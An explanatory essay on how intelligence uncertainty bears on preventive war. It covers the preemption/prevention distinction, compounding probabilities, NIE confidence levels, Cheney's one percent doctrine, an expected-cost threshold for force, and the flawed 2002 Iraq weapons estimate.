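# Intelligence uncertainty and the burden of proof for preventive force

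## Why preventive force depends on an estimate

A state uses preventive force when it attacks to stop a danger that may arise later, although the target is neither attacking nor about to attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 on those grounds, and American leaders gave fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main reason for invading Iraq in 2003. The attacker relies on an estimate, made from incomplete evidence, of what a rival will be able and willing to do in some years' time. The attack may spare the attacker a worse war later if the estimate is right, but it kills people over a nonexistent danger if the estimate is wrong.

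In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up the old reasoning for preventive force as "better now than later": a state that expects to lose ground to a rival would rather fight while it still has the advantage. Levy adds that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it carries the rival over an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. Still, states often hold back. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting the bomb.

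### Preemption and prevention

Preemptive force differs from preventive force, though politicians often call both "preemptive". A state preempts when it strikes to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is about to begin. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) distinguishes the two by who has chosen war. Before a preemptive strike, the enemy has already chosen it, and the state can only decide whether to hit first or absorb the attack. A state that uses preventive force, which Gray calls "shooting on suspicion", chooses war itself when it could instead wait, bargain, build up its own arms or put up with the danger.

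The classic test for preemption comes from Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, who in 1842 condemned a British attack on a steamboat that was carrying men and arms to rebels in Canada. Webster wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". In 1914 the American statesman Elihu Root loosened this test considerably, arguing that a state may act early enough to avoid a situation in which it could no longer protect itself. Gray finds Root's argument sensible but says it describes prevention. The administration of George W. Bush also blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention in 2002, when it used the term "preemption" for a policy that was mostly prevention.

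Preemptive and preventive attacks call for different evidence. An army about to invade has to move troops, fuel vehicles and bring up ammunition, all of which satellites can photograph. Analysts can see these preparations but may still misread them, since a mobilisation can be an exercise or a bluff. A preventive attacker worries about a weapon that does not exist yet and a decision that the rival's leaders may not have made. Analysts have to infer both from purchases, buildings, the movements of scientists and the occasional intercepted conversation.

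Those inferences concern a rival's capability, meaning what it can do or could do by a given date, and its intent, meaning what it has decided to do or would decide to do once able. Gray describes a threat as a guess about capability multiplied by a guess about intent, and trusts the first guess more because political intentions can change overnight. US intelligence agencies took a similar view in the scope note to *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They wrote that a ten-year horizon suited estimating capabilities better than estimating intentions. They also judged that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to. Having the materials and skills for a weapon, but not the weapon itself, is called a latent capability, and many countries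 that do not want a bomb have it.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that the line between preemption and prevention blurs for any leader with a country to protect. If the other side is rearming in breach of a treaty, and war seems certain within the decade, the leader may well feel that the attack is already under way. This is probably right about how leaders feel, but the judgment that war is certain within the decade is itself an estimate, and a far less reliable one than a count of tanks at the border.

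### The chain of beliefs

To think that a preventive attack is worth making, a leader has to believe several things at once. Levy's account of when states choose such attacks supplies most of them:

1. The rival is building the capability.
2. It will finish by a certain date, soon enough that waiting is dangerous.
3. Once it has finished, it will use the capability or coerce others with it.
4. Deterrence will not hold it back, and neither will allies or a build-up of arms.
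5. Force will stop it, for long enough to matter.

Leaders in a hurry tend to give too little thought to how soon the rival could rebuild after a strike. Levy notes that if the rival can rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too temporary to be worth the risk.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each belief has a probability of 0.8. Each on its own is a good bet. The probability that all five are true is

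0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The first four multiply to 0.41, which is the chance that there is a threat only force could stop. So in 59 cases out of 100 the attack is unnecessary, in another 8 it is necessary and fails, and in the remaining 33 it does what the attacker hoped.

Few people see, without doing the calculation, that a scenario made up of likely events can itself be unlikely. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of a 1999 book for intelligence analysts, the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer works through a scenario that requires three events, each with a 70 percent chance. The scenario's probability is about 34 percent, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24 percent. People tend to average the figures instead and arrive at 70 percent. A plausible extra detail also makes a story feel more likely, even though every added event can only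 make it less likely. A briefing that takes a president step by step through a rival's plan, with convincing details at each step, therefore makes the whole sequence seem more likely than it is.

Multiplying the figures works only if each one after the first gives the chance of that step assuming all the earlier ones are true. The figure for coercion, for example, is the chance that a rival which has built the weapon, and finished it on time, will then threaten someone with it. This matters because the steps are related. A government that endures years of sanctions to get a weapon is probably harder to deter than most, so an analyst who ignores that history will set the chance that deterrence fails too low. A government that wants the weapon only because it fears invasion may be very likely to finish it and unlikely to threaten anyone. If an analyst knows only that each of the five steps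 has an 80 percent chance taken alone, the chance of all five together could be anything from zero (a different step fails each time) to 80 percent (they all fail together).

A one-in-three chance is still significant when the danger is a nuclear attack. The probability needed to justify preventive force depends on how much harm would come from using force needlessly and how much from failing to stop a real threat. Under the "one percent doctrine" associated with Vice President Dick Cheney, a far lower probability would have been enough.

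Another problem is that the 0.8s are themselves human estimates, which can be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials of NATO members and partner countries. When these officials gave statements an 80 percent chance of being true, the statements were true 55 percent of the time. Replacing each 0.8 in the chain with 0.55 lowers the product from 0.33 to 0.05.

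That is only a rough illustration. The officials answered survey questions quickly, mostly about current facts, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition rather than of finished intelligence work. Professional analysts may do better. Friedman cites one study that found 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts to be underconfident, and another that found US estimates on nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved. But the presidents and ministers who order attacks rarely go through an analyst's procedures before deciding.

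### False alarms, misses and the burden of proof

An estimate of a threat can be a false alarm, which reports a threat that does not exist, or a miss, which fails to detect one that does. With the same evidence, any rule that reduces one kind of error will increase the other.

Good evidence can still yield mostly false alarms if the thing suspected is rare. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* gives an example from the Vietnam War. A pilot who identifies fighters correctly 80 percent of the time reports that a Cambodian jet attacked him, in an area where 85 percent of the jets are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of his 29 reports of Cambodian jets would be right, so the chance that this one is right is 41 percent. The 15 percent is the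 base rate, which is how common the suspected thing is among similar cases before anyone considers the evidence about this one, and most people ignore it.

Friedman's officials leaned towards false alarms as well. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points, compared with an error of 22 points for statements they gave a 10 percent chance, which were true 32 percent of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but readier to believe something false than to reject something true. Reading about this bias for two minutes improved officials' scores, but the group that did the reading still scored worse on average than if it had answered "fifty-fifty" to every question.

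Since either error can be disastrous, a government needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is mixed. The rule has two parts, which people often confuse. The burden of proof determines which side loses the argument if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose inspectors search a country for a year and find nothing conclusive. The state that wants to attack must hold off if it carries the burden, but it may go ahead if the burden is on the suspected state, which has failed to clear itself. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In court, a prosecutor and a person suing a neighbour both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the other usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

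A state can therefore accept the burden and still set itself an easy standard. Gray, who thinks preventive force is occasionally necessary, wants very good intelligence but rejects any demand for perfect knowledge, arguing that it would rule out preventive action altogether. Lawyers have their own standards. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the use of force, notes that some uses of the term "preventive" cover attacks made without any credible evidence of capacity and intent.

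### National Intelligence Estimates and confidence levels

In the United States, the most authoritative written judgment of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint product of the intelligence agencies. As ODNI describes the process, a senior official, military commander or congressional leader usually requests one. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, circulates the questions, and one or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review it line by line and assign a confidence level to each key judgment, while the clandestine service checks the sources. Agencies that disagree can record a dissent. The heads of the agencies then approve the result. The process normally takes at least several months.

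An NIE is mainly about the other side. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that the agencies do not usually write NIEs to account for the details of planned American actions, including military ones. So a president with a sound NIE on a rival's programme may have good guidance on the first three beliefs in the chain but much less on whether an air strike would work.

A National Intelligence Estimate gives two kinds of rating. One is a probability, which the agencies express in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. The other is a confidence level, which rates the evidence behind the judgment. High confidence generally means the information is of high quality or the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well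 enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or analysts have concerns about the sources.

The probability of an event is separate from an analyst's confidence in that probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads can say "50 percent" with high confidence. Someone handed a bent coin by a stranger may also say "50 percent", but should say it with low confidence because they don't know which side the bend favors. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable fissile material, meaning that they thought it more likely than not but had poor evidence. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" would get that assessment backwards, though it is more dangerous to take "high confidence" to mean "certain".

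The 2015 standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to prevent this sort of confusion, but it has persisted. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper with information up to April 2019, found that the agencies disagreed about what confidence levels measured, and that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had used them without defining them. They also argued that the two ratings are distinct but related. In their example, it would be nonsense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow. That seems right for invasions, because they are rare and only strong evidence could make one nearly certain. For the same reason, an analyst needs hardly any evidence to say that Sylvania will almost certainly not invade tomorrow.

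*Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2017) separates three things that "confidence" can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. The last matters most for preventive force, because the attacker can usually wait. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2013) illustrates this with the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, between 30 and 95 percent, and Obama complained that this gave him more confusion rather than more certainty. If the choice is to act now or never, the spread shouldn't affect the decision, because two equally credible estimates of 40 and 80 percent amount to 60. If the choice is to act now or look for another three months, a 60 percent estimate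 is a reason to keep looking only if foreseeable evidence could soon move it, for example to 95 or 10 percent.

### What hindsight can show

Suppose a state bombs a suspected weapons plant, and ten years later the rival has no weapon. Perhaps the rival was building one and the bombs stopped it. Or perhaps it wasn't building one, would have given up, or would have finished and never threatened anybody. From outside, these histories look the same. Gray writes that after a preventive war against an immature threat, there is no way of ever knowing whether the war was prudent or unnecessary. *Historical Trends on Preemption* likewise warns that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that there was one.

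By contrast, if a state holds back and its rival really was pursuing the weapon, the rival will eventually test it, threaten others with it or use it, and everyone will see who was wrong.

The invasion of Iraq is a partial exception, because it gave American search teams the access they needed to establish that the suspected weapons were not there. An air strike gives the attacker no such access. Even in Iraq, the searchers could establish only what Saddam Hussein had. They could not find out what he would have built over the next ten years without the invasion, or what he would have done with it.

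This lopsided record makes it hard for governments to learn from their errors. Officials remember the misses and can count many of the false alarms as successes. Friedman reports that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically check the accuracy of their judgments, which makes this easier. The false alarms that come to light are mostly ones on which nobody acted. Gray recalls a fashionable theory in the United States in the early 1990s that Japan would be the next great enemy. Americans can now see that the theory was wrong because the United States did not use force against Japan.

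## How likely must a threat be before force is worth its cost?

Because hindsight seldom shows whether a preventive attack was necessary, the decision has to be justified by what the attacker knew beforehand. An attack can be justified even if the threat is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a government that waited until a terrorist nuclear bomb was more likely than not would act far too late. It is harder to decide how far below 50 percent the threshold should be. Vice President Dick Cheney gave the best-known answer, 1 percent.

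### The one percent doctrine

The doctrine comes from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who read the key passage aloud on PBS NewsHour. In November 2001, CIA Director George Tenet told Cheney in the White House Situation Room that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in the London Review of Books (2008), names one of them as Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, once a senior figure in Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Mahmood had helped found a group called Umma Tameer-e-Nau. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that this group once asked whether Libya wanted help building nuclear weapons. The CIA did not know whether al-Qaeda had received the same offer.

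Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that it was not a matter of analysis or of "finding a preponderance of evidence". Suskind told The American Prospect that Cheney had been looking for a different way to think about "a low probability, high impact event". This account relies on Suskind's reporting of a closed meeting, so Cheney's quoted words may not be exact.

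There is a good case for what Cheney said. Suppose a nuclear explosion in a city would kill 300,000 people. A 1 percent chance of that amounts to 3,000 deaths on average, roughly the toll of September 11, and a government could reasonably work hard to prevent an attack on that scale. It might not get conclusive proof of a smuggled bomb until the bomb went off. The United States also could not count on deterrence in the meantime. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, point out that suicide attackers do not fear death and that a group with no home territory offers no obvious target for retaliation. Many of the useful responses also take little effort. Finding the scientists, questioning them and checking Pakistan's stocks of nuclear material would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were far below 1 percent.

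But all of these points are weaker when the suspect is a state and the response under discussion is a war. A government has territory and a good deal else to lose, so deterrence may work. Its weapons programme takes years, which gives inspectors and satellites time to look for it.

### From al-Qaeda to Iraq

Suskind nevertheless claims that the remark set the standard for American policy for years. According to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), he includes the policies that led to war in Iraq. The South China Morning Post's review of Suskind's book describes the doctrine only as defining policy towards al-Qaeda, which is much easier to believe.

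The public record gives the larger claim some support. The National Security Strategy of September 2002, which Stern and Wiener quote, called for anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where an enemy would attack. According to Just Security, the Bush administration read the law of self-defence as permitting force even where the probability of a future attack was "relatively low", and in theory that reading covered Iraq. WUWF's *Former CIA Chief Says Iraq Threat Not Debated* (2007) reported that Tenet later wrote that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about how imminent the Iraqi threat was. Officials who had decided that probabilities did not matter would have had little reason to hold such a debate.

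One would also expect it if they had made up their minds for other reasons. Frontline's *Dark Side* recounts that on the afternoon of September 11, two months before Cheney's remark, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld dictated a note about whether to "hit S.H.", meaning Saddam Hussein, at the same time as bin Laden. Soon afterwards Bush's advisers voted four to none, with Rumsfeld abstaining, against including Iraq in the immediate response plans. In his memoir, as quoted by Salon (2007), Tenet recalls "no mention of WMD" in that discussion. Senior officials were therefore considering an attack on Iraq before Cheney had formulated the doctrine, and at least once they did so without mentioning the weapons the doctrine was supposed to be about.

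The officials also did not need a 1 percent rule. Waldron supposes that those who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance at about one in three or one in five. Bush spoke in 2002 of "clear evidence of peril", which suggests a chance well above 1 percent. With estimates that high, a threshold of 10 percent would also have let them go ahead. We therefore cannot tell from Iraq whether they applied Cheney's rule or a more ordinary one to bad estimates. The case that the doctrine caused the war is weak, though it may well have made it easier to stop asking how good the evidence was.

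### The expected-cost rule

Whether 1 percent is too low depends on four quantities: the probability p that the threat is real, the harm H it will do if nobody stops it, the chance e that force removes it, and the cost C of force. In the chain of five beliefs described earlier, p is the chance that the first four are all true, and e is the chance that the fifth is true.

A state that holds back has an expected cost of pH. A state that attacks pays C whatever happens, and it still suffers the harm if the threat was real and the attack failed. Its expected cost is therefore

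C + p(1 − e)H

Force has the lower expected cost when this is less than pH, which simplifies to

p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by eH gives the threshold probability:

p > C/(eH)

Suppose H is 1,000 and C is 50, in units that combine deaths, destruction and money, and e is 0.5. The threshold is then 50/(0.5 × 1,000), or 10 percent. Someone who insists that a threat must be more likely than not is in effect assuming that C is at least half the harm an attack could be expected to avert if the threat were real.

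The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Harm (H) | Cost of force (C) | Chance force works (e) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 50% |

For 1 percent to be the right threshold, eH must be a hundred times C. If force has an even chance of working, the harm must be 200 times the cost. Counting only deaths, a 1 percent chance of an explosion that would kill 300,000 people therefore allows a response that kills up to 1,500. Arresting some scientists would fall well within that limit. Waldron puts the Iraqi deaths that followed the 2003 invasion at tens or hundreds of thousands. A war that killed 100,000 people to prevent one such explosion would need a probability of at least 33 percent, even if it were certain to succeed.

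Cheney's statement also goes further than setting a low threshold. Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty means replacing p with 1, so a state attacks whenever eH exceeds C. With the figures in the table's first row, attacking when the true probability is 1 percent has an expected cost of 55, compared with 10 for holding back.

The earlier chain of beliefs shows how much calibration matters. With every belief at 0.8, p is 41 percent and the threshold is about 6 percent, so force looks like an easy choice. With every belief at 0.55, the figure taken from Friedman's officials, p falls to 9.2 percent and the threshold rises to 9.1 percent, so the arguments for and against force are almost evenly balanced.

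Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, defended this way of thinking in December 2004. Healy (2004) quotes his example in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* in order to mock it. In the example, an adversary has an even chance of attacking once it has finished arming, and an attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending 15 on defences would reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike would cost 5 and remove the danger completely, so the victim should strike. Posner's historical illustration is the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936.

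Posner's version improves on the simple formula by comparing force with the best alternative, which is often better than doing nothing. But its answer depends almost entirely on the strike's cost. If the strike cost 40 instead of 5, the defences would be the better choice. The Rhineland is also a convenient example because we now know what Germany did next.

In his commentary on preventive war, Posner also denies that imminence should be an absolute condition for using force. He thinks it still matters, because people give future harms less weight than present ones and because future threats are hard to gauge, as the failure to find Iraq's weapons showed. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a harm of 1,000 ten years away counts as 614 today, which raises the probability needed to justify force from 10 percent to about 16 percent. But Posner doubts that one should discount lives and national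 survival like money.

His son Eric Posner and the economist and lawyer Alan Sykes applied the argument to international law, which allows states to use force with the authorisation of the UN Security Council or in self-defence, usually taken to mean defence against an imminent threat. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) model a state's decision to use force against a "rogue" state, and conclude that under certain conditions it may be proper to widen the exception to what they call preemptive self-defence. Much of that would be preventive force. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2005) complained in *Rational choice theory and laws of war* that such modelling looked like familiar realism in a specialised vocabulary. He may be right, but the vocabulary helps to explain what the imminence requirement is for. When an attack is imminent, p is close to 1 and there is no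 time left to learn anything. A state that wants to drop the requirement has to show that force is still worth its cost when p is lower and there is time to learn more.

The calculation cannot rule out preventive war completely, if one accepts it and sets aside the objection that people have a right not to be killed for what their government may do later. The philosopher Dipert argues that whatever level of justified belief one demands, some preventive wars will meet it, and that advancing technology makes this more likely. More destructive weapons lower the threshold by raising H, but they may also raise C if the target already has some of them.

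### The value of waiting

A state considering a preventive attack can usually wait, find out more and strike later if it has to. The discussion so far has covered only the choice between attacking now and never attacking.

Take the same figures with p at 20 percent, twice the threshold. Striking now costs 50 plus a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000, which comes to 150. Doing nothing costs 200. Now suppose that the state can first carry out a conclusive test, perhaps an inspection of the suspected site, and that force will work just as well afterwards. In 80 cases out of 100 the test clears the rival and the state pays nothing. In the other 20 it attacks, at a cost of 50, and has an even chance of suffering the harm anyway, for a total of 550. The expected cost of waiting is

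0.2 × (50 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 110

Waiting is better than attacking immediately by 40, because it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss of 50 from a needless attack. So the likelihood of a threat can be well above the threshold without justifying an immediate attack.

The usual reply is that force will not work as well later. A rival can bury its laboratories, spread them around the country or simply finish the weapon. If the chance of success falls to e′ by the time the test is complete, waiting costs

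0.2 × (50 + (1 − e′) × 1,000)

and this reaches 150 when e′ is 0.3. Waiting therefore remains better until force has lost two-fifths of its original effectiveness.

Later wars may also cost more. In a discussion for the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Scott Silverstone identified this as the basic logic of preventive war. But if force remained equally effective, its cost could rise from 50 to 250 before waiting became the worse choice, because a state that waited would use force in only one case out of five. If the risk is instead that the rival strikes during the test, waiting is better unless a real threat has more than a 44 percent chance of doing its harm before the results arrive.

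More generally, waiting is better when

(1 − p)C > p(e − e′)H

as long as an attack would still be worthwhile after a positive test. The left side is the expected saving on needless attacks, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking real threats less effectively. At a probability of 50 percent, the state can afford to let e fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. At 90 percent it can hardly afford any fall. Waiting is thus worth most when the threat is doubtful, which is when a low threshold does most to encourage an attack.

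Few real tests are conclusive. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of real threats but wrongly incriminates 20 percent of harmless rivals. A positive result raises the probability of a threat from 20 to 50 percent, so the state attacks, while a negative result lowers it to 6 percent, so the state holds back. The expected cost is 136, still lower than 150. But if the test classifies only 60 percent of each group correctly, a negative result leaves the probability at 14 percent, which is above the threshold. The state would then attack whatever the result, so it should not pay for the test or delay for it.

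Cheney's original problem also seems to differ from an invasion in how much time there is to investigate. Once terrorists have a bomb and are moving it, the chance of stopping them may fall sharply within days, and an inspection is unlikely to settle the matter in time. A suspected state programme, with large buildings and years of work ahead of it, usually leaves more time to investigate before striking.

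### Precaution against catastrophe

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects Cheney's rule, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay when they would have to pay for precautions now and the benefits would come much later. Finally, risk, where one can put a probability on the danger, differs from uncertainty, where one cannot.

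The point about delay fits climate policy better than it fits war. Leaders have an incentive to go to war too soon, because voters will punish a leader who fails to stop an attack, while one who fights an unnecessary preventive war can often say that it worked.

Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) treats panic and utter neglect as opposite errors. In Waldron's summary, Sunstein objects that the one percent doctrine leaves out too many of the possible downsides of a response. Regulators who ban a new drug may prevent a disaster like thalidomide, but they also leave patients with the disease that the drug would have treated. Sunstein calls dangers that a precaution itself creates or increases "substitute risks". Waldron's example is Iraq, where the attempt to avert one danger brought mass death, civil war and an occupation so expensive that the United States could not use force on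 the same grounds anywhere else.

Cheney's doctrine resembles environmental policy's precautionary principle, which in its basic form holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Bush warned that waiting for threats to "fully materialize" meant waiting too long. Stern and Wiener compare this to a remark by Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down. They observe that the American right tends to favour precaution against enemies and oppose it for pollution, while the left does the reverse. A 2004 article in the London Review of Books noted that Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war could be put in the same neutral language of precaution.

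In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues. If a 1 percent chance of disaster is enough to rule something out, it rules out both leaving a hostile government alone and fighting a war that has a 1 percent chance of spreading. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits.

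Stern and Wiener want governments to examine all the risks that a measure would raise or lower, and to have experts in a White House office do this for counterterrorism measures before anyone carries them out. The White House already reviews health and environmental regulations this way. It is odd that an invasion gets no formal cost-benefit analysis when a limit on arsenic in drinking water does. The analysis would be much rougher for an invasion, but someone would at least have to write down a figure for C.

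Such a review would also have to count the harm done by restraint. Nzelibe and Yoo (2006), in *Rational War and Constitutional Design*, complain that scholars worry about wars the United States should not have fought and rarely about those it should have. Their main example is the Second World War, where congressional resistance delayed American entry and, they think, earlier entry would have benefited both the country and the world. Yoo had been a Justice Department lawyer under Bush, and the essay defends presidential control over war. Its point that failing to fight can also be an error is still sound, but it doesn't justify a threshold as low as 1 percent, because the formula already counts the full harm of a missed threat against restraint.

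### Where the calculation can go wrong

If force carries a catastrophic risk of its own, that risk can be included in C. Suppose that an attack has a 1 percent chance of setting off a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent. With H at 1,000, this adds 10 to C and raises the threshold only from 10 to 12 percent. But it also rules out attacking on a 1 percent threat. With an even chance of success, such an attack lowers the probability of disaster by only half a percentage point, so it is not worth making if it adds half a point or more itself. Raising H does not change this, because it makes both dangers worse in the same proportion.

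Healy mentions the worry that adversaries may be thinking about preventive war in the same way. If each of two governments knows that the other will attack on a slight suspicion, each has more reason to strike first, so a policy meant to respond to a 1 percent danger helps to create a greater danger.

The threshold also depends on whose losses C includes. Blum and Luban (2014) note in *Unsatisfying Wars* that a state that uses force to lower its own risk does so by raising the risk to outsiders. A government that leaves out foreigners' losses will greatly underestimate the harm of a preventive war. If the attacker would lose 50 and the people of the target country would lose 150, C is 200 rather than 50, and the threshold is 40 percent rather than 10.

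The formula is also easy to abuse. An advocate of war who cannot make a threat seem more probable can always make it sound worse, which lowers the probability needed to justify force. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) repeats a satirical blogger's calculation that puts the chance of an attack from the moon at five in a billion and the harm at the end of all life on Earth and a solar system full of radioactive debris. If attacking the moon first cost 50 and were sure to work, the formula would justify it whenever H exceeded ten billion, and it is hard to prove that the end of the world would do less harm than that.

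The best defence is to use the average harm from a real threat, since the worst case is only one possible outcome. Suppose a rival with the weapon has a 99 percent chance of using it for coercion, with a harm of 100, and a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a harm of 10,000. The average harm is 199. With C at 50 and e at 0.5, the threshold is then about 50 percent. An advocate who uses 10,000 instead gets a threshold of 1 percent, because he implicitly assumes that every real threat ends in catastrophe. Sunstein is right that people can also underrate catastrophes, but the average still includes the catastrophe, which accounts for about half of the total in this example.

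A deeper problem is that nobody can estimate small probabilities reliably. The expected harm is ten times greater at 1 percent than at 0.1 percent, but analysts would need hundreds of comparable cases to tell which figure was more accurate, and for hostile weapons programmes they have at most a few dozen. Even at 10 percent, the estimates of Friedman's officials were badly wrong. Richard Posner admits that the likelihood of future threats is hard to gauge but does not think this is a compelling argument against preventive war. He has a point, since a decision not to attack also relies on a guess.

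The economist John Quiggin addresses this reply in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004). He agrees that ignorance also affects the choice not to fight, but argues that the symmetry is only apparent and that the case for caution is strong. The value of waiting is one reason to agree with him, since a state that wrongly holds back can often correct its mistake when better evidence comes in, but it cannot undo an invasion.

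Quiggin prefers a general rule against preventive wars to a fresh calculation each time, because people tend to overestimate their own capabilities. *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) argues that perfectly rational decision makers would do best to judge each case on its merits, but that human beings are not perfectly rational. A fixed rule would forbid a few wars that were worth fighting. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how often leaders who think they have found such a war are right, and leaders have a poor record of judging probabilities.

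Eliminating the worst case can itself be dangerous, though some people consider it the safe course when a threat's probability is unknown. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* identifies serious problems with this approach when it would impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. A preventive war can easily do all of these. A rough probability range is often a more useful guide. If analysts can say only that the chance of a threat is between 0 and 5 percent, and the threshold for using force is 10 percent, they can advise against an attack without a better figure. If the range runs from 5 to 30 percent, the best use of the next few months is probably to narrow it.

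Finally, a 1 percent test picks out many suspects at once. Imagine 20 governments, each with an independent 1 percent chance of posing the threat. The chance that at least one of them does is 18 percent, but attacking all 20 would cost 1,000 on the original figures and avert an expected harm of only 100. A shared measure, such as tighter control of nuclear materials, that halved the danger from every government for a total cost of 40 would avert the same harm and be well worth its cost.

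No government could attack all 20, and a rule that treats every 1 percent chance as a certainty gives it no way to rank them, so it must choose among them for some other reason. Waldron describes how American authorities repeatedly sent large numbers of soldiers to Grand Central Station in 2003 because they suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital images. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded. Bertram (2008) notes in *The one per cent doctrine* that the US government did not apply the same standard to climate change, although that too was a potential catastrophe.

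## Estimating capability: Iraq's weapons in 2002

The expected-cost rule requires a probability, and the US government never worked one out for Iraq. Its closest substitute was a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate, which US intelligence agencies finished on October 1, 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise the war. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

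The key judgments appear in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. The agencies felt sure that Iraq had dangerous capabilities but admitted that they knew little about what it would do with them. They had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons and whether he might share them with al-Qaeda.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no substantial chemical stockpile, no biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. President Bush then set up an inquiry, the WMD Commission, under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. Its *Case Study* (2005) concluded that just about the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq's missiles could fly farther than the UN allowed.

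The agencies had worked fast, because Senator Richard Durbin had asked for the estimate only on September 9. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry, they had never before produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They held one all-day meeting on the draft and sent it to no outside reviewers. A senior official said in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. He was probably right, and the analysts who took part, whose mistakes had begun years earlier, doubted that more time would have changed their main judgments.

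### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organised weapons programme. Inspectors and defectors soon showed that Iraq had one. It had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The agencies also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. They thought it might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made 30,165.

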